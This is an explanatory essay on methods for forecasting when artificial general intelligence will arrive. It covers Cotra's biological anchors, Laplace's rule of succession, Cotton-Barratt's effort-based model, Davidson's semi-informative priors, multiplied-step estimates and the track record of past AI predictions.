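| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
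| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain performs by age 32, or in about 10⁹ seconds. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total is 10²⁴ operations. At 10¹⁸ per second, it is 10²⁷, the figure in Epoch AI's summary. Cotra used a higher median because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because a low figure would have meant that AI systems of the time had a good chance of already being transformative.

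For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that each had the nervous system of a nematode, a very simple worm. Together they would perform about 10²⁵ operations per second. Over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

The three brain-sized networks account for 65% of the weight. Each would do as much computation as a brain to process one second of experience. They differ in their "effective horizon length", the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. For a model that answers true-or-false questions about a sentence, the horizon might be the length of the sentence, but if a model runs a company, the results of a decision could take years to appear, so training would need far more data. Cotra's short horizons go up to about 17 minutes, her medium ones up to 12 days and her long ones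 up to 32 years. The genome anchor combines a long horizon with a much smaller model, which has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, fewer than a billion.

### Past the lowest anchor

Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train PaLM, a language model from 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by Scott Alexander, the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold per year. If that growth continued for four years after PaLM, the largest runs would now use

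2.5 × 10²⁴ × 3.6⁴ ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This is an extrapolation, but it is well above the lower count for a human lifetime (10²⁴) and not far below the higher one (10²⁷).

Cotra's medians assume 2020 methods, but better algorithms have since let developers achieve more with the same computation. By Alexander's figures, this improvement is about threefold per year. Over six years that compounds to a factor of about 700, so the largest runs would be equivalent to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is 30 times Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor and about 1/300 of her median for the short-horizon network.

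AI has not yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so a human lifetime's worth of computation apparently isn't enough with present methods. Cotra already thought it unlikely to be enough, and gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. If we drop that anchor and scale up the other weights, the medium-horizon network rises from 30% to just under 32%. One likely reason the lifetime anchor failed is that it leaves out evolution, which had already shaped much of the newborn brain's design.

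Those who believe that AGI has already arrived could accept the same figures as the sceptics but conclude that the lifetime anchor was about right. The anchor is also not a strict lower limit, because engineers might find a method that learns more efficiently than a brain.

### How growth swamped the anchors

Cotra expected AI to become transformative when developers could afford the necessary computation. She gave about an 8% chance that this would happen before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. These dates now look late to many people, and in 2022 she moved her own median estimate to 2040.

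The main error had little to do with biology. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6-fold per year in effective computation, which takes both larger training runs and better algorithms into account. The actual rate was about 10.7-fold. Starting from the 10²³ FLOP that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, constant growth would reach each median in these years:

| Anchor | At 3.6-fold per year | At 10.7-fold per year |
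|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Human genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| All of evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates are later than those in the column for slower growth because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. Growth at 10.7-fold per year probably can't last until 2037 either, since it depends partly on companies spending more each year. But the table shows why the choice of anchor mattered less than one might expect. The evolution anchor is ten trillion times as large as the lifetime anchor, yet growth at the faster rate covers that difference in 13 years. A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model did little more than assume that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law was the wrong trend, but he was right that the result depended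 mainly on a growth rate.

Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a study which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image recognition program had halved every 16 months (about a 1.7-fold improvement per year). She assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three years, partly because researchers couldn't directly optimise for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Her assumed rate, 1.3- to 1.4-fold per year, was less than half of the actual rate. Alexander suggests that image recognition was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the improvements. Cotra had said that she had done very little research on this part of the model.

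In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. John Crox later found that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's newer growth figures. Alexander is encouraged that this matches current expectations. But many people with those expectations have been watching the same trends, so their agreement doesn't confirm the model's estimate of how much computation AGI needs.

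### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, rejected the whole method. According to Astral Codex Ten, he didn't trust the anchors and expected a new discovery to make the calculation irrelevant. An estimate based on the muscle power of birds wouldn't have helped anyone predict that people would learn to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late, because if existing methods weren't going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

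Alexander replies that no such discovery had been made by 2026 and that progress had come mostly from computation and steady improvements, as Cotra assumed. He still accepts that Yudkowsky was right about the direction of her error. The reply is a strong defence of her account of the past six years but a weaker defence of the anchors, because progress could be smooth for years and still stop well short of AGI, or reach it at a level of computation unrelated to the brain.

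Alexander also uses METR's results to narrow down the anchors. He argues that the shortest horizons can't be enough for AGI, because current models can complete most tasks that take people seconds. But METR measures the length of tasks a trained model can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon concerns how much data it takes to judge a change during training. A model might learn to carry out long tasks by training on many short ones, so METR's results are only indirect evidence about Cotra's horizons.

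Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* accepts most specific criticisms of the method but argues that it can still bound the date. This is a better use of the anchors than treating their average as a prediction. However, the evolution anchor is an upper limit only if intelligence didn't evolve on Earth through unusual luck and if simulating an environment for the evolving creatures takes little computation. Cotra herself thought there was a 10% chance that every anchor was much too low.

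Other attempts have had similar trouble. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* describes a report in which reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by more than a factor of a thousand. The report explained this in its introduction and concentrated on how to respond to different possible events.

### A proof that AGI is out of reach?

Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. If the time grows with the cube of the size, a problem twice as big takes eight times as long, but if the time doubles with each additional bit of input, going from 50 bits to 100 multiplies it by about a quadrillion. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, and that any system companies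 produce in the next few decades will therefore be at best a "decoy".

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has far better conditions than any real engineer. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The researchers also grant that human thought is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist.

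Her task is to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit, that satisfies

P(A's behaviour is human-like) ≥ h/b + ε.

Here b is the number of possible behaviours and h is the number a person might plausibly show in the situation, so h/b is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε can be very small. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten are human-like, she needs to do only slightly better than 1%. She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

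The proof compares her task with an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives example inputs with yes-or-no answers, and a guarantee that either some short, fast program predicts every answer correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to work out which is true. An earlier theorem shows that the puzzle is intractable, assuming a widely believed but unproven conjecture in computer science.

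Now suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. We could give it the examples from the puzzle and test the resulting program on new ones. If a perfect program existed, her method would at least sometimes find a program that beat chance, and otherwise its programs would do no better than chance. After enough attempts we would know whether a perfect program existed, which would solve the puzzle quickly. But the puzzle has no fast solution, so her method can't exist.

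Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof covers a different learning problem from Dr Ingenia's. Dr Ingenia's examples are of human behaviour, but the puzzle's examples can come from almost any process that a computer can run efficiently, so a method could work on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle. The proof shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

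Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to show that the proof is flawed. Every step still works, so no program could feasibly learn to classify the photographs, yet programs have done so since 2012. The same reasoning would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can exploit. A person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, for example, whereas the outputs of a good encryption program look random to anyone without the key. Van Rooij and colleagues made the learning problem easier than the real one by providing perfect data, but they also made it harder by requiring the method to work on examples that have nothing to do with people. Their result is therefore not a lower limit on the difficulty of AGI, although they say that the real problem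 must be at least as hard as their idealised one.

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to take account of inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning method that help it with some problems and not others. Image recognition networks, for instance, are built on the assumption that a cat looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Children seem to have good biases for learning to behave like people, since they learn it from a limited number of examples, but engineers might never find equivalent ones. Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved human-like behaviour to be learnable either, and van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

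Even a correct proof of this kind would describe how the work grows as situations become more complex, not how much work AGI takes at the complexity people deal with. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is intractable in the same sense, but programs have found the shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities.

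## How can a problem of unknown difficulty be forecast?

Nobody has found useful limits on the difficulty of AGI, so some forecasters start with how long people have worked on it without success. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, applies equally to a run of failures.

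Suppose that each year of work has the same chance p of success, and that nobody knows p. Laplace treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which averages 1/(n + 1) over all values of p. The chance of n + m failures in a row averages 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that m more failures follow n failures, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of success within m more years:

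m / (n + m + 1).

AI research is conventionally dated to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If nobody has built AGI in the 70 years since, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 10/81, or 12%, chance of success in the next ten. Physicists began serious work on controlled fusion in about 1951. After 75 years without a commercial power plant, the chance for the next decade is 10/86, also 12%. The two problems get the same forecast because the rule uses only elapsed time and doesn't account for NIF's energy gain or anything AI systems have learned to do.

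In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson applied the rule to AGI and found it far too optimistic about new projects. Before any work has begun, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. These figures also depend on the arbitrary choice to count each year as one attempt. If each month counts as an attempt, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%, and if each two-year period does, it falls to 83%.

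After 70 years without AGI, the choice of time unit hardly changes the forecast. Counting in years gives a 12.3% chance of AGI in the next decade, and counting in months gives 12.5%. The forecast still depends heavily on how optimistic people were at the start. Those who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take centuries should now put the chance of it arriving in the next ten years at much less than 12%.

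### When even the order of magnitude is unknown

In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt measures difficulty by effort instead of years. He wanted a way to choose between problems whose difficulty people can't estimate even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor, settling a famous conjecture about prime numbers, or creating a machine superintelligence. Giving every child a laptop would also be hard, but people can estimate roughly what it would cost.

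He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty D, and that people solve it when their total effort reaches D. As a rough test of deep ignorance, he asks whether there is any amount X for which you would give more than a 30% chance that D lies between X and 10X. If there isn't, you don't know D's order of magnitude.

For problems like this, he suggests spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that D is as likely to be between 10 and 100 units as between 100 and 1,000. This is only an approximation to anyone's real beliefs, but it is easy to work with. Suppose people have already spent some amount of effort without success, and the most the problem could need is b times that amount. The chance that they solve it by the time their total effort has grown k-fold is then

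ln k / ln b.

| Most the problem could need, compared with effort so far | Chance of success if total effort doubles | Chance if it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 10% | 33% |
| 1 million times | 5% | 17% |
| 1 trillion times | 2.5% | 8% |

Nobody knows b for AGI, but this matters less than one might fear. Raising b from a thousand to a trillion makes it a billion times as large, yet divides the chances by only four. (With b at 1,000, each factor of ten has a 33% chance of containing D, so that row narrowly fails Cotton-Barratt's test.)

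Laplace's rule gives a very different answer. It implies about a 50% chance of success by the time the total number of years doubles, ten times the figure in the middle row. The rule is close to one member of a family of models that Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed for the difficulty of general-purpose AI. In these models, the chance that a problem is still unsolved after total effort grows k-fold is

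k^(−α),

where α describes how quickly the chance of a very long wait falls away. Laplace's rule corresponds to an α of about 1. To get the 5% in the table, α would have to be about 0.07. Cotton-Barratt points out that it is hard to choose α from first principles, and thinks people may find it easier to suggest an upper limit on the difficulty.

His even spread can fail when people know something about the cost of part of the job. A fusion power plant needs magnets or lasers, thick walls and a building, so the problem can't be solved for less than the cost of these, however clever the missing idea is. A slow but certain method would instead cap the difficulty. Simulating evolution would do this for AGI if anyone could be sure that it would work and knew how much computation it required.

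The model also assigns a small chance of success to the next dollar, even when researchers can see that they aren't that close. Cotton-Barratt's example is that another $100 spent on fusion today won't solve it today. He thinks this error matters little for deciding whether to fund a problem, though it matters more for forecasting the next year.

### What counts as effort?

The formula depends on how fast total effort grows, and this is where AI and fusion differ most. Sarma and colleagues report that the computation used to train the leading AI models has grown four- to sixfold per year since 2010. If effort means the computation in the largest training run, and b is a million, fourfold growth gives a chance of

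ln 4 / ln 1,000,000 = 10%

in the first year. For fusion, suppose that the total amount of money ever spent grows by 5% per year. This figure is only an illustration, but a field that has been spending money for 75 years can't easily double its total in a year or two. With the same b, the chance in the first year is 0.35%.

It isn't obvious that computation is the right thing to count for AI. Davidson used the number of published AI papers, which had grown by about 11% per year over two decades, as a guide to growth in researcher-years. That growth rate gives a much lower chance:

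| What counts as effort | Growth per year | First-year chance if b = 1,000 | If b = 1 million | If b = 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for AI | fourfold | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| AI researcher-years | 11% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Money for fusion (illustration) | 5% | 0.7% | 0.35% | 0.2% |

Counting researchers instead of computation divides the chance for AI by 13, which leaves AI and fusion only about a factor of two apart. So the model gives AI a much better chance than fusion only if we assume that AGI mainly needs computation, which Amodei and LeCun disagree about.

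A value of b that is reasonable for one kind of effort may also be unreasonable for another. If AI researchers had worked for a total of a million years so far, a million times that much work would occupy everyone on Earth for more than a century. A forecaster who counts researcher-years should therefore probably use a smaller b, which raises the chance somewhat.

Forecasting from computation is difficult because its rapid growth can't last. If computation grew fourfold per year, it would grow a millionfold in ten years, and the model would make AGI certain by then. Suppose instead that fourfold growth continues for five years and then drops to 5% per year. The first five years would bring about a thousandfold growth and a 50% chance of AGI. If AGI hadn't arrived by then, the chance of it arriving in the sixth year would be only 0.7%. On this model, people who expect AGI soon and people who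 expect a long wait if it doesn't come soon can both be right.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept the basic structure of Laplace's rule but replaced its most unreasonable assumption. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, before AI research had made any progress. Each year this person learns how many people work on AI, how much computation researchers use, and that nobody has yet built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what chance this person should give to AGI by 2036, where AGI means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person for no more money.

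Laplace gave the first year a 50% chance of success. Davidson chooses a lower starting chance, 1/N, by looking at how often comparable projects succeed. In his simplest version, after n failed years, the chance of success within m more is

m / (N + n + m − 1).

When N is 2, this is Laplace's rule. In 2021, Davidson counted 64 failed years up to the start of 2020 and a further 16 years to forecast, up to the end of 2036. Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of success in those 16 years. Davidson's central choice, an N of 300, gives 16/379, or 4%.

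He based that choice on four reference classes, which are sets of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect:

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Resulting chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | at least 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | at least 0.5%; 4%; 12% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 9% |
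| Inventions that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6% |

For ambitious technologies, he lists 11 successful projects, which took a median of 75 years. Because a list of successes makes ambitious projects look easier than they are, his cautious estimate gives AGI a 25% chance in its first 100 years. He uses the limit for technologies under development in 2020 to check his method. If he gave each of ten transformative technologies a high chance, he would have to expect several of them within a decade, which he thinks unrealistic. The data on mathematical conjectures are the best of the four, but he considers that class the least informative because proving a theorem isn't much like building AGI.

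The starting date of the count matters less than one might expect. Davidson also tried starting in 5000 BC, since people have tried to save themselves work since ancient times. If every year since then counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to about 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. When he weights each year by its technological progress, the millennia before 1956 count as only 139 years, and the chance is 3%.

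Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rises when he counts effort instead of years. In one version, each 1% increase in total researcher-years is a new attempt. At 11% growth there are about ten attempts a year, compared with about four in a field that grows at 4.3%, the average for American research. This raises his central estimate from 4% to 8%. Counting 1% increases in the computation used for the largest training run raises it to around 15%, partly because some versions start the count much later. Davidson combines the three approaches, allows an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrives at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

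Computation has since grown much faster than Davidson's more cautious scenario allowed. That scenario assumed that the largest training run in 2036 would cost $100 million and that each dollar would buy a hundred times as much computation as in 2020, giving about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the growth rate that Alexander reports, the largest runs were already near 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. More than 90% of the scenario's attempts have therefore taken place, ten years early. Unless one of them has produced AGI, Davidson's imaginary hermit would count them as failures, but would also expect many more attempts by 2036 than the scenario allowed.

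### Does the reference class decide the answer?

Davidson says his results depend most on the starting chance, and that choosing it takes highly subjective judgement. Even within his preferred reference class, the cautious lower limit and the optimistic estimate give chances that differ by a factor of more than 20.

A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that introduced his work, argues that the method should work equally well for other technologies in the same classes, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, and medicine that extends lives faster than people age. Fusion power is another. If N is 300 and each year counts as one attempt, the method gives both AGI and fusion a 2.6% chance of being achieved in the next decade, so it distinguishes them no better than Laplace's rule did.

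Davidson's method can't show whether fusion or AGI is closer, but Davidson meant it as a starting point to adjust with other evidence, and we have much more evidence about both than their ages. The method can still show what an extreme forecast assumes. Davidson argues that anyone who gives AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036 can't be relying mainly on the failures since 1956. They must have thought from the outset that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years, and they need an argument for that.

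A critic quoted in *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects, more basically, that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" of AGI or to give it a probability. No researcher in 1956 could have built AGI by being lucky that year. Davidson agrees that the separate attempts are unrealistic, but says the method doesn't depend on them. You can treat the method as a way of describing how much total effort AGI might need.

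He also tested a model in which AGI requires several steps in a fixed order, so that success in the first few years is almost impossible. He kept the chance of success within the first 100 years the same. After about 50 years, the two models' yearly chances of success differed by less than a factor of two, because a person who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow for the possibility that only one remains.

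### Ten steps multiplied together

Other forecasters try to list the steps that remain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, give each of ten steps a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded:

| Step | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than people | 40% |
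| Running them costs less than $25 per hour for work equal to one person's | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't stop progress | 70% |
| AI systems themselves don't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't stop progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't stop progress | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't stop progress | 95% |

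"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies the probabilities of a series of necessary steps and gets 0.4%. Its target is much more demanding than most definitions of AGI, because the systems must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at no more than human cost, and companies must have deployed them on a large scale. The paper gives a 60% chance that someone will invent the algorithms by 2043. The step about learning lowers the probability to 24%, and the steps about running costs, robots and factories account for most of the remaining fall. The 0.4% figure is therefore not a forecast of when a laboratory will first build AGI.

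The lowest probability in the list, 16%, depends on an unusually high estimate of the brain's computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, while Davidson uses a median of 10¹⁵ from a report by Joe Carlsmith. If the brain does 100,000 times less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think, human-level systems may be much cheaper to run. Raising this probability from 16% to 80% would bring the total to 2%.

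That is still low, as almost any product of ten probabilities will be. To reach a 10% chance overall, the ten steps would need to average about 79%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that their framework is "almost fated to produce low odds" and consider two ways it could be unfair. They might have left out other routes to the same goal, or judged each step on its own instead of assuming the previous steps had succeeded. They believe they have avoided both mistakes.

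Judging each step on its own can be a very large mistake, because the steps often share causes. Imagine ten steps with an average probability of 58%. If they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.58¹⁰, or 0.4%. Now suppose that there is an even chance that AI progress is generally easy, which would make each step 95% likely, and an even chance that it is generally hard, which would make each step 21% likely. Each step still has a 58% chance on average, but the chance that all ten succeed is

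0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.21¹⁰ = 30%.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. A well-known example is the journalist Nate Silver's 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of becoming the Republican presidential candidate. Silver named six hurdles, gave Trump about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself prove that the forecast was bad. But a candidate who clears the first three hurdles is probably stronger than people thought, so he has a better than even chance at the fourth.

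Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjust their estimates for earlier success, sometimes downward. They think AGI would make regulation and war more likely, because governments would feel threatened. They adjust upward for factories, since a world with AGI would build them faster than today's. The main doubt is whether they adjust enough. If machines learned faster than people, there would be a large new supply of engineers to work on chips and robots, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect semiconductor physics to limit how much this helps.

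A list of steps is also more useful for fusion than for AGI. Engineers know that a power plant needs enough energy gain, walls that survive the neutrons and a supply of tritium, among other things, so they can argue about the probability of each. Nobody has such a list for AGI. Davidson modeled AGI as a combination of several independent achievements, without assuming how many remained. With a fixed 25% chance of success in the first 100 years, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% with one achievement to 5% with two and 7% with a hundred. This kind of model gives a goal with many parts a low probability only if the goal was unlikely at the outset or we know that several parts are still missing.

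### How past predictions turned out

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of their 2012 study, the most common predictions placed AI 15 to 25 years away, experts contradicted one another, and their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

The last of these findings, that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting AGI, came from an error in how the researchers built and interpreted a spreadsheet. Grace (2016) explains the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and Armstrong and Sotala agree with her. People still repeat the finding, and Sarma and colleagues quoted it without the correction ten years later. The error means that the study doesn't support the finding, but it doesn't show that experts are good at predicting AGI.

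AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* concludes that predictions about AI are probably less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative. It says the likely causes of overly early predictions are that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. A survey from the early 1970s supports the point about publication. Most of the computer scientists surveyed didn't expect human-level AI by 2014, whereas several well-known public predictions from before 1980 gave dates that have now passed.

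A date that keeps moving doesn't by itself show that forecasters are doing badly. Under Laplace's rule, after n years of failure there is an even chance of waiting at least another n + 1. Someone who followed the rule would have expected to wait 11 more years for AGI in 1966, 31 in 1986 and 71 today, so their date would have receded even faster than in the fusion joke. By contrast, people who always say "twenty years" have learned nothing from the delay. If there really had been an even chance of success in every twenty-year period since 1956, the chance of still waiting after 70 years would be

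0.5^(70/20) = 9%.

That is low enough to cast doubt on the forecast, though not low enough to rule it out.

Some early AI researchers were too optimistic. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop thought that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of the field's central problems in a single summer. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an attendee, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined several cases, including Dartmouth, and found that experts were generally overconfident and did worse than models. Companies have made the same mistake more recently. Allyn-Feuer recalls that several large carmakers promised in 2016 to deliver unsupervised self-driving cars by 2021 and failed to do so.

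Experts have also been too pessimistic. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". That same month Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and a team led by Enrico Fermi produced one in Chicago nine years later. Rutherford had good reasons to doubt the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find a better one.

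Recent forecasts of AI benchmark scores have often been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% by June 2022, but it scored 50%. Forecasts of AGI itself have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The newer date isn't necessarily more accurate, but a shift of about 37 years in six years suggests that the 2020 forecasters knew much less than a single date implied.

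### No fire alarm

In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that people shouldn't count on a clear warning before AGI arrives. He cites a 1960s experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a form. Three quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argues that AGI will have no equivalent, and that many researchers will still think it is decades away when it is close.

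People close to a breakthrough have sometimes badly misjudged how far off it was. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that flight was fifty years off, and Fermi at first considered a chain reaction only a remote possibility. These cases suggest that most experts' expectation of a long wait for general artificial intelligence is weak evidence that the wait will be long.

But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that AGI is near. If he is right, there would be no alarm whether AGI were imminent or decades away, so the absence of one is little evidence either way. He also chose examples in which the experts were too pessimistic. Fusion researchers in the 1950s were just as closely involved in their field, and they expected success much too soon.

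Sarma and colleagues suggest agreeing on warning signs in advance, which would make them harder to explain away. Their examples include an AI system that can complete several-week software projects without help, and AI doing more than half of AI research. People who expect a long wait for AGI would have to reconsider if either happened, though neither would prove that AGI was close.

### Forecasting without knowing the difficulty

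Forecasters can begin by giving ranges wide enough to reflect their ignorance. Physicists who measure well-defined constants make their error bars too narrow, so people who forecast AGI should expect to do the same. A forecaster who thinks that AGI will most likely arrive in 2035 could still give a substantial chance to 2028 and to 2080. Even a range this wide rules out some plans. For example, a government that accepted it couldn't responsibly assume either that AGI will arrive within five years or that it won't.

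Separate forecasts for different circumstances are often more useful than a single overall forecast. With b at a million, Cotton-Barratt's formula gives a 52% chance of AGI in the next ten years if training compute keeps growing fourfold a year for five years and then slows to 5% a year. If growth slows to 5% immediately, the chance is 3.5%. Someone who thought both cases equally likely would give an overall chance of 28%, but that number leaves out how much the chance depends on compute growth. With the separate forecasts, anyone can track that growth and revise their estimate towards 52% or 3.5%.

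Sarma and colleagues recommend such conditional forecasts because officials need to know how their own choices would change the outcome. They also note that forecasts can influence the outcomes they predict. An optimistic forecast attracts money and talent, which may bring AGI closer, and a pessimistic one may drive them away.

Forecasters can also practise on nearer and better-defined targets. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that most early AI forecasts did badly because their targets were much vaguer than a chess rating. They asked a small group of experts what research on AI forecasting should focus on, and the priorities included checking forecasts against results and finding better measures of performance. Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI against results, but forecasters can predict benchmark scores a year ahead, repeatedly, and learn from their errors.

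A near target is most informative when people who disagree about AGI also disagree about the target. Suppose you give even odds that present methods are enough for AGI. If they are, you think there is an 80% chance that an AI system will complete a month-long software project unaided by the end of next year. If they aren't, you think the chance is 40%. Should a system succeed, your probability that present methods are enough rises to

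(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%,

and if none does, it falls to 25%. If you had given the project an 80% chance in both cases, the result would have told you nothing about AGI, however impressive it was.

Success with short-term questions may not carry over to long-term ones. Sarma and colleagues describe a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions about current events, discussed the risks from AI for months and still disagreed substantially. The experts knew more about AI and the superforecasters had better forecasting records, but neither group had made a forecast about AGI that could yet be checked, so there was no track record for deciding whose judgement deserved more weight.
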